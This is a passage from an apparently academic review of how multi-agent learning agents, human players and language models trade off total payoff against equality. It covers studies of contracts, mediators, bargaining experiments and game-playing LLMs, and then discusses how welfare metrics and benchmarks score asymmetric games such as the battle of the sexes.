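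In the coin and Harvest games with unequal rewards, whether to scale the rewards depends on why they differ. If 1.5 and 0.5 are two scales for the same benefit, scaling corrects a mistake. If they are amounts of money or food, scaling hides that one player gets three times as much.

### Contracts from an outside party

A designer can change the rules of the game instead of the agents' objectives. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) adds a learner called the principal, which offers all agents the same share s of their earnings and keeps the rest. Agents differ in a hidden skill that multiplies their rewards. They can reject the offer, and acting under it has a fixed cost. For any given set of actions, changing s moves wealth between the principal and the agents without changing the total.

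The principal maximises its own profit minus λ times the variance of wealth across all parties, itself included. Without the profit term, an outcome in which nobody earns anything could be optimal. Tłuczek and colleagues tested this objective in a coin game with two agents. A coin is worth 1 to an agent of the same colour and 0.2 to the other, multiplied by the agent's skill. Equality is measured as one minus the Gini index, so 1 means equal wealth.

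| Arrangement | Total wealth | Poorest party | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No principal (agents only) | 44.6 | 18.0 | 0.952 |
| Principal seeks only profit | 3.4 | −0.2 | 0.200 |
| Fixed share of two thirds | 45.5 | 11.2 | 0.947 |
| Principal with variance penalty, λ = 1 | 45.5 | 14.7 | 0.992 |

The variance penalty improved equality without reducing the total, but the agents did not benefit. The total was 45.5 and each of the three parties received at least 14.7, so neither agent can have averaged more than 16.1, which is less than the poorer agent had without a principal. The principal took nearly a third of the wealth, which counts as fair under the equality score.

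The scores may also make single episodes look more equal than they were. Three parties with these totals could have a variance of at most about 0.4, but the reported variance is 13.7. The equality score and the poorest party's wealth therefore probably describe averages over many episodes, some of them much less equal.

In Gather-Trade-Build, a more complex game where agents collect resources, trade and build houses, a small penalty of λ = 0.1 did best. Total wealth was 306.4 and the poorest party had 75.5, compared with 171.0 and 63.0 without a principal. Variance was also highest at this setting, since it grows with the square of the amounts. Raising λ to 1 cut the variance by three quarters but left the poorest party with only 33.1. Results differed widely between the five training runs, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

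A shared contract does little to change the conflict between B and S. In a single round of the asymmetric battle of the sexes, the row player earns four times as much as the column player at B, whatever share the principal offers. The principal can influence the gap only over time, for example by offering a larger share when the less skilled agent is about to collect a coin.

### Mediators that choose who leads

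*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) gives the outside party, a mediator, the narrower power of choosing which agent leads at each stage. The leader acts, and the others respond with whatever action gives them the highest immediate reward. The mediator learns to maximise the smallest total return of any agent. It also keeps a record of past rewards, so a leader that acts fairly is more likely to lead again.

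These are the payoffs in three of their two-player games, with the leader's first.

| Game | Leader acts fairly | Leader acts selfishly |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 6, 6 | 7, 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2, 1 | 3, −2 |
| Resource collection | 4, 4 | 5, 1 |

In a four-step game of Chicken, a permanent selfish leader would earn 28 and the follower 8. If two selfish agents took turns leading, each would earn 18, but with fair leaders each would earn 24. Simple rotation therefore equalises payoffs without giving leaders a reason to act fairly. The mediator reached the best possible result in Chicken and came close in the prisoner's dilemma. It beat fixed leaders, rotation and voting in both games.

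In a test with a simple mediator, an agent learned to act fairly for three steps of Chicken and selfishly in the fourth, because a leader has no future turn to lose at the last step. When the mediator could threaten to transfer rewards at the end of the game, the agent acted fairly in all four steps.

In all these games, the fair action also produces the larger total payoff, so the mediator never has to choose between fairness and the total. It would have to choose in the asymmetric battle of the sexes, where each leader would pick their own favourite concert and the other player would follow. A mediator that maximises the smaller payoff would let column lead every round, while one that maximises the total would always let row lead.

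## What people and language models choose in such games

Experiments with paid human players only partly support the assumption that a cooperative person would pick the equal split and that an agent should do the same. People who can talk and sign a single deal mostly choose equal shares when doing so reduces their combined earnings only a little, and mostly give up equality when it reduces them a lot. People who can't talk often fail to settle on any pattern, and many of those who do settle take turns. "Equal" in these experiments means equal amounts of money, which is not necessarily equal satisfaction.

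### One deal, with conversation

In *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2018), pairs of people had two minutes to agree on one contract from a short list. Each contract specified how many points each player would get, and a point was worth 5 pence. The players could chat freely, and a contract became binding once both had clicked on it. If they ran out of time, both earned nothing. The 112 participants, at the University of East Anglia, each played 22 games and changed partners between games.

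Every list had one equal contract. Some also had one unequal contract, such as (40, 120), which makes the game asymmetric. Others had both an unequal contract and its mirror image, (120, 40), which makes the game symmetric. The table shows the share of pairs that chose each kind of contract. The remaining pairs did not agree.

| Equal contract | Unequal contract | Asymmetric game: equal | Asymmetric game: unequal | With mirror image: equal | With mirror image: unequal |
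|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80 | 40, 120 | 93% | 2% | 95% | 4% |
| 70, 70 | 40, 120 | 91% | 9% | 83% | 17% |
| 60, 60 | 40, 120 | 64% | 30% | 79% | 13% |
| 50, 50 | 40, 120 | 32% | 59% | 46% | 43% |
| 40, 40 | 40, 120 | 5% | 93% | 4% | 85% |
| 50, 50 | 40, 70 | 61% | 36% | 71% | 27% |
| 50, 50 | 40, 240 | 30% | 61% | 36% | 51% |

About 56 pairs played each game, so a single percentage could easily be off by 10 percentage points, but the overall pattern is clear. In the asymmetric games with (40, 120), the share choosing equality fell from 93% to 32% as the equal contract dropped from 80 each to 50 each. At 40 each, the equal contract paid the worse-off player no more than (40, 120) did, and almost nobody chose it. Nearly two thirds chose (60, 60) even though it pays 40 points less in total than (40, 120), so people were not simply maximising the total.

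The share of the total that pairs give up by choosing the equal contract does not by itself explain their choices. Choosing (70, 70) over (40, 120) gives up 12.5% of the total, and 91% of pairs did so. Choosing (50, 50) over (40, 70) gives up less, 9%, but only 61% of pairs did so. The worse-off player would lose 30 points under the unequal contract in the first game, compared with 10 in the second. Galeotti and colleagues therefore divide one player's gain from the unequal contract by the other player's loss. This ratio is about 1.7 for (70, 70) against (40, 120), 2 for (50, 50) against (40, 70), and 7 for (50, 50) against (40, 120). Pairs generally chose the unequal contract more often when the ratio was higher.

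These figures suggest that most people would choose (2, 2) over (4, 1) if they had to choose once after a chat, though this is a rough guess from two inexact comparisons. When play moves from (2, 2) to (4, 1), the row player gains 2 and the column player loses 1, so the ratio is 2. In the experiment's game with that ratio, 61% chose equality, but the worse-off player there stood to lose only a fifth of their payoff, not half. The payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2) also have the same Nash product. The products are nearly equal for (70, 70) and (40, 120), at 4,900 and 4,800, and 91% chose equality in that game.

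In about a quarter of the symmetric games, the players also used the chat to play rock-paper-scissors, which served as a fair coin toss to decide who would get their favourite unequal contract. They usually typed their choices when the countdown reached an agreed number. Losers almost always complied, although nothing forced them to. Nearly half of the unequal agreements in the symmetric games were reached this way.

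In the asymmetric games, players used rock-paper-scissors only 1.9% of the time. When the choice was between (60, 60) and (40, 120), 30% of pairs reached a standoff in which each player proposed the contract they preferred, and none of these pairs settled it with rock-paper-scissors. People seem willing to let chance decide between two contracts that differ only in which player gets more, but not between an equal contract and an unequal one with a larger total. This fits the reasoning behind the 2021 games, which Stastny and colleagues designed so that a fair coin would no longer satisfy everyone.

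Players also seem to choose an equal contract more often when it lies between two unequal ones. With (40, 120) as the only alternative, 32% chose (50, 50), but adding (120, 40) raised this to 46%. Independence of irrelevant alternatives implies that adding an option should never make the equal contract more popular. Galeotti and colleagues explain the result as a compromise effect, in which each player gives up their favourite contract and settles for the one in between.

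The evidence for this effect is borderline. Across all eleven pairs of games, adding the mirror image raised the average share choosing equality from 35% to 40%, with a p-value of 0.05. Only two of the eleven comparisons are individually significant at the 5% level, and in three the share fell. If the effect is real, experiments that put the equal split in the middle may overstate how attractive it would be in the asymmetric battle of the sexes, where (2, 2) is at one end of the efficient line and the halfway point is alternation at (3, 1.5).

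### One choice, without conversation

With chat and binding deals, 94% of pairs reached an agreement, but coordination is much harder without them. *The Pizza Night Game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) tested 200 people who could not talk and got no feedback between games. Each player saw a table with two discs and chose which to claim. Players earned the value of their disc if they claimed different ones, and nothing if they claimed the same one. In some games, each player had one disc nearby and one far away, so taking the near one was an obvious rule.

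Unequal pay and conflicting preferences always occur together in the battle of the sexes. The Pizza Night game separates them, because one player earns more than the other whichever disc each takes, but neither cares which disc they get. The table shows how often two randomly matched players would have coordinated.

| Game | Unequal pay | Conflicting preferences | With a near disc | Without a near disc |
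|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | no | no | 80% | 46% |
| Pizza Night | yes | no | 73% | 44% |
| Battle of the sexes | yes | yes | 51% | 38% |

Unequal pay alone lowered coordination by 7 points when there was a near disc, a barely significant difference, although the inequality was sometimes large (£17 and £4). Conflicting preferences lowered it by another 22 points. So the players' conflicting preferences are the main difficulty in the battle of the sexes, and their unequal earnings matter much less.

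In one version of their game, Isoni and colleagues also let players coordinate on either £17 and £4 or £4 each, so the unequal outcome left neither player worse off. With no near disc to guide them, 94% of the players who would get £4 either way and who claimed exactly one disc chose the unequal outcome. An agent trained with a penalty for being behind would prefer £4 each, however small the penalty. Together with the very low demand for (40, 40) in the contract experiment, this suggests that people rarely deny another player a gain just to be equal, and that they ask for equality when it also pays them more.

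Generosity can cause a failure to coordinate. In the battle of the sexes with payoffs of £10 and £11 and no near disc, only 21% of players who claimed one disc chose the more valuable one. The rest presumably tried to be polite or expected the other player to take it. Two players from this group would claim different discs only 33% of the time, compared with 50% if they both chose at random. With payoffs of £4 and £17, 73% chose the more valuable disc, so two players would claim different discs 39% of the time. Players can fail because both insist or because both yield, as trained agents do when each defers to the other in the matrix game.

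### Taking turns or settling for less

Players who meet repeatedly can take turns, even if they can't talk. In *Compromise and Coordination* (He and Wu, 2018), 208 people in Shanghai played 30 rounds of a battle of the sexes that paid (250, 50) or (50, 250). For about half of them, a third action paid each player 100 if both chose it. Some kept the same partner throughout, while others changed partners every round within groups of six. The table shows how many pairs or groups settled on each pattern in the second half of the experiment.

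| Setting | Took turns | 100 each | One player's favourite | No successful pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same partner, two actions (21 pairs) | 16 | not available | 2 | 3 |
| Same partner, three actions (20 pairs) | 9 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Changing partners, two actions (10 groups) | 0 | not available | 1 | 9 |
| Changing partners, three actions (11 groups) | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |

In this symmetric game, taking turns pays each player 150 per round on average. That is as equal as the compromise of 100 each and better for both players, so a preference for equality over a larger total can't explain why the seven pairs chose the compromise.

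He and Wu think the compromise attracted people because it is simple. Pairs that chose it settled after about four rounds on average, while pairs that took turns needed more than six. The two groups did not differ significantly in their attitudes to risk. The compromise lowered earnings, though. When people kept the same partner throughout, they earned an average of 121 per round without the third action and 101 with it. The published version of *Compromise and coordination* (He and Wu, 2020) adds a follow-up experiment in which many of the compromisers switched to taking turns after playing the repeated game several times, so inexperience was probably part of the reason they had compromised.

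For people who changed partners every round, the compromise worked like the lever that pays 0.9 in the coordination game of Hu and colleagues. Strangers could find it because it was the only outcome that stood out. Coordination rose from 53% to 75%, but average earnings did not rise, because the compromise paid less. In the asymmetric battle of the sexes, however, two outcomes stand out, (2, 2) as the only equal outcome of a single round and (4, 1) as the one with the largest total. Strangers might disagree about which feature matters.

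*Compromise or Alternation?* (2026) reports a follow-up that varied how unequal the two concerts were but kept the compromise at 100 for each player. In it, 96 students from Tsinghua University played 20 rounds with the same partner before moving to a new one. Taking turns was the most common strategy in every version.

| Payoffs at the two concerts | Rounds with successful coordination | Rounds at 100 each |
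|---|---|---|
| (250, 50) and (50, 250) | 87.4% | 11.6% |
| (220, 80) and (80, 220) | 90.9% | 9.6% |
| (180, 120) and (120, 180) | 89.4% | 1.9% |

The paper concludes that greater inequality makes people more likely to choose the equal compromise, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In the version with the least inequality, both concerts give each player a payoff of at least 120, so the compromise is worse for everyone and people had a good reason to avoid it regardless of fairness.

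Only the comparison between (250, 50) and (220, 80) isolates the effect of inequality, and the compromise rates there differ by 2 percentage points. *Compromise or Alternation?* reports a p-value of 0.04 for this difference, which matches a calculation that counts every round twice, once for each player, and treats all rounds as independent. Counting each round once gives about 0.15, which is still too low because rounds played by the same pair are related. When the paper compares the strategies that pairs settled on, the difference in compromise is not significant (p = 0.44). It also states that turn-taking was more common at (250, 50) than at (220, 80), but its own test shows the opposite.

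### Repeated play when the total and equality conflict

Romero and Zhang (2018), in *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games*, ran the human experiment closest to the 2021 matrix game. In their battle of the sexes, the row player's favourite outcome gives (10θ, 0) and the column player's gives (0, 10), where θ ranges from 1, which makes the game symmetric, to 5. Each player loses 1 point if they fail to coordinate. The 144 participants, at the University of Arizona, could not talk, and each match lasted 67 to 142 rounds.

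When θ is above 1, the players can choose among several defensible patterns. The table shows each pattern's average payoffs per round for θ = 2, and the share of all 288 asymmetric matches (θ from 2 to 5) that settled on it.

| Pattern | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | Share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always row's favourite (largest total) | 20 | 0 | 5% |
| Alternate | 10 | 5 | 23% |
| Row's favourite once, then column's θ times (equal payoffs) | 6.7 | 6.7 | 18% |
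| Always column's favourite (smallest efficient total) | 0 | 10 | 5% |
| None of these | varies | varies | 49% |

Very few pairs maximised the total, and equally few settled on the efficient outcome with the smallest total. The pairs that maximised it therefore look more like one player giving in to a stubborn partner than both players agreeing on a utilitarian rule. Alternation was slightly more common than equal payoffs, and is almost exactly what the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions select in this game.

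Simplicity may again explain part of this. Alternating takes two steps, but equal payoffs at θ = 5 require a six-round cycle. People could manage cycles that long, and one pair kept up a 17-round pattern. The LOLA policies could not reliably follow any intermediate pattern except alternation, so the human results are better evidence that alternation appeals to players who have other options.

About half of the matches never settled, often because the players disagreed about what was fair. Romero and Zhang found that row players tended to signal that they wanted to alternate, while column players tended to hold out for equal payoffs. In one match with θ = 2, neither player gave way, and each earned about 4.5 points per round, when equal payoffs would have given them 6.7 each. The row player's proposal would have given the column player 5, so the column player earned less by refusing a deal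 that looked unfair. Stastny and colleagues' term "normative disagreement" describes this match well.

The conflict also made coordination harder for people with no earlier experience of the game. Pairs who started with the symmetric version settled on a recognised pattern about twice as often as pairs who started at θ = 5. (The paper lists 58% against 25% for any pattern and 67% against 33% for the equality-based patterns alone. The two pairs of figures are probably swapped, because the equality-based patterns are a subset of all patterns.) The share of rounds in which players coordinated differed less, at 64% for the symmetric version and 57% for θ = 5. For comparison, LOLA agents from different runs coordinated in about 45% of rounds in the asymmetric battle of the sexes, though those agents had stopped learning and the payoffs were different.

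Earlier games affected which standard people used. Half of the groups started at θ = 1 and moved up to 5, and the other half started at 5 and moved down to 1.

| Order of games | Alternated | Equal payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric game first | 34% | 14% |
| Most unequal game first | 12% | 22% |

In the symmetric game, alternating gives equal payoffs, so people can learn to alternate without deciding what they mean by fairness. They then often keep alternating when the payoffs become unequal. People who start with very unequal payoffs have to decide what is fair from the start. If both players had already reached equal payoffs with earlier partners, their chance of doing so again was 86 percentage points higher. Training runs from different seeds may differ for a similar reason, because each pair of agents builds on whatever pattern it happened to find early.

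These percentages are hard to apply to the payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2) for two reasons. The column player gets 1 at B in the 2021 game but nothing at the outcome with the largest total in Romero and Zhang's game, so people might accept the utilitarian outcome more readily in the 2021 game. But players in the 2021 game can also get equal payoffs by choosing S every round, without a cycle. Judging by how many people chose He and Wu's simple compromise, that should make equality considerably more popular. Alternation would no longer have the advantage of simplicity and might become less common.

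### When inequality shows who should yield

Unequal positions can also make coordination easier. In *Beyond Hawks and Doves*, Bigoni, Blazquez De Paz and Le Coq (2024) had 432 people in Bologna play a version of hawk-dove, a game much like Chicken. The players chose among eleven levels of aggression, could not talk, and changed partners every round.

In the symmetric version, every pure equilibrium gave 24 to the player who yielded and 76 to the other. In the unequal version, the stronger player got 35 and the weaker player 65 if the stronger one yielded. If the weaker one yielded, the stronger player got 87 and the weaker player 13.

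Players in the unequal version did worse at first but improved faster. By the end, they reached an equilibrium in an estimated 46% of rounds, compared with 24% in the symmetric version. The strong players, as a group, took the yielding role 97% of the time, so the weaker side usually earned more. Final payoffs were also less unequal than in the symmetric version, because a split of 65 to 35 is more even than one of 76 to 24.

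This worked because the equilibrium where the strong player yields is the less unequal one, and yielding is also fairly safe for the strong player, who gets at least 35 that way. Choosing the fairer equilibrium also did not reduce the total, which was 100 in every pure equilibrium. In the asymmetric battle of the sexes, by contrast, S is more equal but B has the larger total, and neither player has relatively more to lose from a standoff, so inequality gives the players a reason to argue without a clear sign of who should yield.

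### Copies of one language model

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about games and fairness. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this training lets copies of the same model coordinate in a single round without communicating. The study used two large hosted models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and eleven smaller models with downloadable weights. The researchers told each copy that it was playing with another copy of the same model and should maximise its own reward. They rotated the action labels so that a habit of picking the first option would not look like coordination.

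Each pair was scored by its total payoff. A score of 1 is the largest possible total, 0 is the total in the worst equilibrium that treats the players alike, and −1 is the smallest possible total. The example battle of the sexes has the same payoffs as the ordinary Bach or Stravinsky game, so a score of 0.5 in it means that the players meet about 74% of the time.

GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the battle of the sexes, the prisoner's dilemma and a game about contributing to a shared benefit. It scored at least 0.86 in the other four types of game. Some small models did far worse than chance. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in the battle of the sexes. With the example payoffs, that score would mean the players met only about 6% of the time. Such conversions are approximate because the tested games had varying payoffs and up to five actions.

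Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that identical reasoning helps when both players should choose the same action and hurts when they should choose different ones. Several small models scored below −0.5 in games where the players had to differ. The battle of the sexes can take either form. The players have to match if the actions are two concerts, but they have to differ if the actions are "insist" and "yield", as in Romero and Zhang's version. A model tested on this game could therefore succeed or fail because of how the researcher labelled the actions, even though the payoffs were the same.

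The example game also can't show whether a model prefers a larger total or equal shares, because its two good outcomes, (3, 2) and (2, 3), have the same total and the same smaller payoff. The same is true of any battle of the sexes with mirrored outcomes, such as (10, 7) and (7, 10). A model that always picks one of them may be following a label or favouring the first player, so its choice doesn't reveal a welfare function. Pairing a model with itself also leaves out disagreements between developers, who may have trained their models towards different ideas of fairness.

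### Cooperation scores and bargaining

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, most of them repeated for ten rounds. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Coordination rates varied much less, from 62% to 85%.

The similar coordination rates don't show that the models resolve bargaining problems in similar ways. Each rate pools two versions of the battle of the sexes with four other games. One of those four is matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, so the players have no common goal. In the battle of the sexes, a pair that always goes to one player's favourite concert coordinates as often as a pair that takes turns. The nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4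 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with one trial for each combination. These trials could not show what patterns two such models would work out together.

When the models divided a fixed amount, they demanded between 32% and 51% of it, and Affonso reports that a model's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma did not predict its demand. If so, a model that looks very cooperative in a social dilemma could still demand a large share when bargaining. But Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models, which include the most cooperative ones, demanded between 32% and 41%, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more. This suggests some connection between cooperating more and demanding less, so the independence of the two is not well established.

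In ultimatum games, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the amount, compared with a human average of about 40%. The amount is fixed, so an equal offer doesn't reduce the players' total. These offers are therefore weak evidence that the same models would choose (2, 2) over (4, 1), where the equal outcome lowers the total from 5 to 4.

Behavior can also change between versions of a model. Among OpenAI's small models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. If bargaining behavior changes as much, two agents that have worked well together could come into conflict after a developer updates one of them.

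Galeotti and colleagues' asymmetric contracts would test language models more directly. The share of human pairs choosing equality in those games ranged from 0% to 93%, depending on the contracts, so researchers could measure how much equality must reduce payoffs before a model gives it up, and compare the result with people's choices. They would need to test each model in both roles, since a model that chooses (50, 50) only when it would otherwise get 40 is acting in its own interest. Pairing models from different developers, with and without chat, would then show whether they agree on how large a reduction justifies giving up equality.

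## Scoring agents when total and equality conflict

In the asymmetric battle of the sexes, each successful way to play comes first under at least one common metric. One of these metrics is an equality index, usually one minus the Gini index. For N players with rewards R, it is

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

With two players, this reduces to 1 − |V1 − V2| / (2(V1 + V2)). The table scores four pairs of policies by their average payoffs per round.

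| Policy pair | Payoffs | Total | Smaller payoff | Equality index | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.70 | 4 |
| Always S | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Alternate | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 4.5 |
| Always miss | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

Agents that never coordinate have no equality score, because the formula divides zero by zero. Programmers sometimes avoid this error by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, but the index then equals 1, the same as for agents that always reach (2, 2). With two players, the index is still 0.5 when one takes everything, so the 0.70 for (4, 1) is closer to the bottom of the scale than it looks.

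The index also doesn't measure losses that both players share. Alternating scores 0.83, and so do two players who each toss a private coin, because the row player earns twice as much as the column player in both cases. In the March draft by Stastny and colleagues, LOLA agents lost about half their reward when they played with strangers instead of their training partners, but their equality score would have risen slightly, from 0.83 to 0.85. Comparing agents' scores with those of random play, as Papadopoulos and colleagues do, would reveal this problem.

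### Changing the units

Multiplying only the row player's rewards by a positive constant gives neither player a reason to act differently, but it can change which policy pair scores highest.

| Row's rewards | Largest total | Largest smaller payoff | Highest equality | Largest Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | always B | always S | always S | alternate |
| Unchanged | always B | always S | always S | alternate |
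| Halved | three-way tie | alternate | alternate | alternate |
| Quartered | always S | always B | always B | alternate |

Doubling the row player's rewards does not change the rankings, but it does change the margins. B's lead over S in total reward grows from 25% to 50%, and the equality index at S falls from 1 to 0.83. With these rewards, no efficient outcome is perfectly equal, so an equality score is hard to interpret unless the best attainable score is reported with it. Halving the row player's rewards removes the conflict, and quartering them reverses the rankings on every metric except the Nash product. Doubling the column player's rewards affects the rankings in the same way as halving the row player's.

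Adding a constant to the rewards can also distort the equality index. If both players receive 10 extra points every round, the index for always playing B rises from 0.70 to 0.94. The Nash product avoids this problem if it measures gains over a baseline. For this reason, *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models in 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, subtracts each player's lowest payoff.

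### Melting Pot's battle of the sexes

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou et al., 2022) presents a suite of more than 50 environments and 250 scenarios for testing agents with unfamiliar partners. Researchers train a focal population of agents, then place some of them among background bots they have never met. The main score is the average reward of the focal players alone.

In the suite's battle of the sexes, players walk around a map collecting Bach and Stravinsky tokens and then interact, with the usual payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3). The two-player version has eight scenarios with four kinds of partner. This table shows the focal player's best response to each kind and the approximate payoffs when both players commit fully.

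| Partner | Best response | Focal player's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks its own favourite | give way | 2 | 3 |
| Always picks the focal player's favourite | go along | 3 | 2 |
| Copies the focal player's last choice | keep picking own favourite | 3 | 2 |
| Takes turns | switch with the partner | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A high score therefore requires an agent to recognise what its partner is doing and adapt, which the amTFT(w) agents of 2021 could not do. This ability is valuable but different from fairness, since the best-scoring agent yields to stubborn partners, takes the larger share from accommodating ones, and takes turns only with partners that also take turns.

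Agapiou and colleagues write that the game exposes "a tension between reward for the group and fairness between individuals". The payoffs create little of this tension, because players can take turns and get equal shares without lowering the total. They also call the game asymmetric because each player has a fixed role, but its payoffs are symmetric in the sense used here.

With payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), the same scoring would favour different outcomes in different roles, because it measures only the agent's own payoff. Suppose the partner copies the focal player's last choice. A focal row player then earns 4 by always playing B and 2 by always playing S, so the score favours the larger total. A focal column player earns 1 by always playing B and 2 by always playing S, so the score favours equality.

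Melting Pot's normalisation would make an egalitarian row player look even worse. Its scale runs from the score of an agent that acts at random to that of an "exploiter", a self-interested agent trained directly on the test scenario. With the copying partner, a row player that chooses between concerts at random would average 1.5 and a successful exploiter would average 4. A row player that reliably reached (2, 2) would score only 0.2 out of 1.

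The normalised scores can also overstate how well agents perform. In Melting Pot's coin game, random agents do so badly that every trained agent looks good by comparison. Agapiou and colleagues inspected the agents' behaviour and found that none had learned to cooperate.

For practical applications, they suggest also measuring the average and the inequality of the background players' rewards. The average would show how much an agent lowers its partner's reward. The inequality measure doesn't help in the two-player game, which has only one background player. The relevant gap there is between the focal player and its partner.

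### Games and yardsticks in recent work

Recent papers on opponent shaping mostly use games in which total payoff and equality do not conflict. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, test their method only in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* adds matching pennies, Chicken, Stag Hunt and a cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma.

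*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (November 2026) charts self-play results for three matrix games. To make the games comparable, it divides the reward per round by the payoff from mutual cooperation, which is 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken and 4 in Stag Hunt, so a value of 1 means full cooperation.

This metric doesn't work in the asymmetric battle of the sexes because two outcomes could count as mutual cooperation, and whichever one we choose as the baseline, the other scores 25% higher. If we choose B, we divide each player's payoff by what that player gets at B and average the results, so always playing S scores (2/4 + 2/1)/2 = 1.25. If we choose S, always playing B scores (4/2 + 1/2)/2 = 1.25.

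The paper's tournament uses a different score, an agent's own reward scaled from the worst entrant to the best. This score doesn't measure an agent's lead over its opponent, so the new method could come first in the prisoner's dilemma even though it earned less than its opponent in six of eight pairings. In Chicken, it came third, but first when the researchers left out one rival. An agent's rank in such a tournament therefore depends on which other agents take part.

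*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this conflict. In its game Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, so the total is largest when the player who values the coins more gets all of them. In a single round, that gives the players 100 and 0, while an equal split of the value gives them about 9 each. But each player is equally likely to be the one who values the coins more, so over many rounds the policy with the largest total also gives equal shares. If one player had the higher value in three rounds out of four, the players would receive an average of 75 and 25 under the same policy, and the game would test what agents do when the two goals conflict.

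Their results also show that a total may not show who benefits. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents averaged 41.6 each when they played each other. Against agents trained to maximise the sum of rewards, they averaged 44.9 and their partners 37.1. The total barely changed, from about 83 to 82, but the trained agents earned a fifth more than their partners. In a second splitting game, the total was higher when the trained agents took advantage of a cooperative partner (about 237) than when they played each other (about 220).

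Broader benchmarks have similar gaps. GT-HarmBench includes 141 battle-of-the-sexes scenarios, but Cobben and colleagues deliberately use only symmetric games, arguing that asymmetric ones mix the decision to cooperate with differences in power or information. They define utilitarian, worst-off-first and Nash welfare, and find that all three favour the same outcomes in 90% of scenarios. The exceptions are all in Chicken, where they make up about two fifths of the scenarios. The main paper reports only the utilitarian results, which is reasonable for these games, but the three measures agree largely because the games are symmetric.

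Their main score is the share of choices that reach the best outcome, with no credit for second best. In the asymmetric battle of the sexes, always playing B would score 100%, alternating would score 50%, and always playing S would score 0%. Agents that reliably reached (2, 2) would score no higher than agents that never coordinated.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas, rescaling payoffs so that a player gets 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. When the players could sign contracts to pay each other, one version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14. No outcome in these games has a larger total than full cooperation, so a score above 1 reflects a favourable split as well as cooperation, with other players getting less than their cooperative payoff.

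Some studies report both the total and its distribution. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) gives the total number of apples eaten and the Gini index of the agents' individual counts. It also compares training for the largest total with training for proportional fairness, an objective that usually ranks outcomes as the Nash product does. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of social dilemmas, reports rewards alongside cooperation measures designed for each game. Such measures require a designer to decide beforehand which actions are cooperative. In the asymmetric coin game, the designer would have to decide whether Blue's solo coins are theft or a fair share.

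### What to report

Researchers should report both players' payoffs for every run. A total and an equality index are not enough, because a total of 5 and an index of 0.70 could describe (4, 1) or (1, 4). Averaging over runs can also hide inequality. In the Chicken experiments of *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, each pair of ordinary learners settled on one of two equilibria, each favouring a different player. If half the pairs settle on each equilibrium, the average payoffs are equal even though no pair shared equally. For repeated games, researchers should also report the order of play, because average payoffs do not show whether players took turns.

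A paper should also state its welfare function, what it counts as a reward, and the units of its rewards, because changing the units alone can reverse a ranking. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* measures fairness using only individual rewards, and notes that an earlier study also counted gifts between agents. The same agents could look fair by one method and unfair by the other. For language models, the wording of the prompt also matters. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoffs to their stories about the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, the share of choices that maximised the total fell by 10.6 percentage points.

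Testing an agent in both roles helps show whether it is following a principle or its own interest. Melting Pot's copying partner would be useful for this test because it lets the agent determine the outcome. The agent's choices in the asymmetric battle of the sexes would then suggest the following explanations.

| Choice as row | Choice as column | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| B | S | seeks its own payoff |
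| B | B | seeks the larger total |
| S | S | seeks equal shares |
| S | B | defers to its partner |

An agent could also choose B in both roles because it is biased toward the label. Dividing the row player's rewards by four would help rule this out, because S would then have the larger total. Melting Pot's own agents would need further training to take this test, since each one learned and played only one role.

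Partners should include strict and flexible agents with other welfare functions, because self-play reveals little about how agents handle disagreement. Even in GT-HarmBench's symmetric games, scores were 6 percentage points lower on average when different models met, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

Papers should report how many runs failed or were discarded, and give the averages with and without them. Piche and colleagues report that two of their eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour. If both earned the greedy payoff of 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six must have averaged about 46, compared with the reported 41.6 for all eight. The average over all runs reflects the method's reliability, while the average without failures describes the agents it produces when it works. Stastny and colleagues left out the utilitarian runs that ended at S, so only the average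 without those runs is available for that method.

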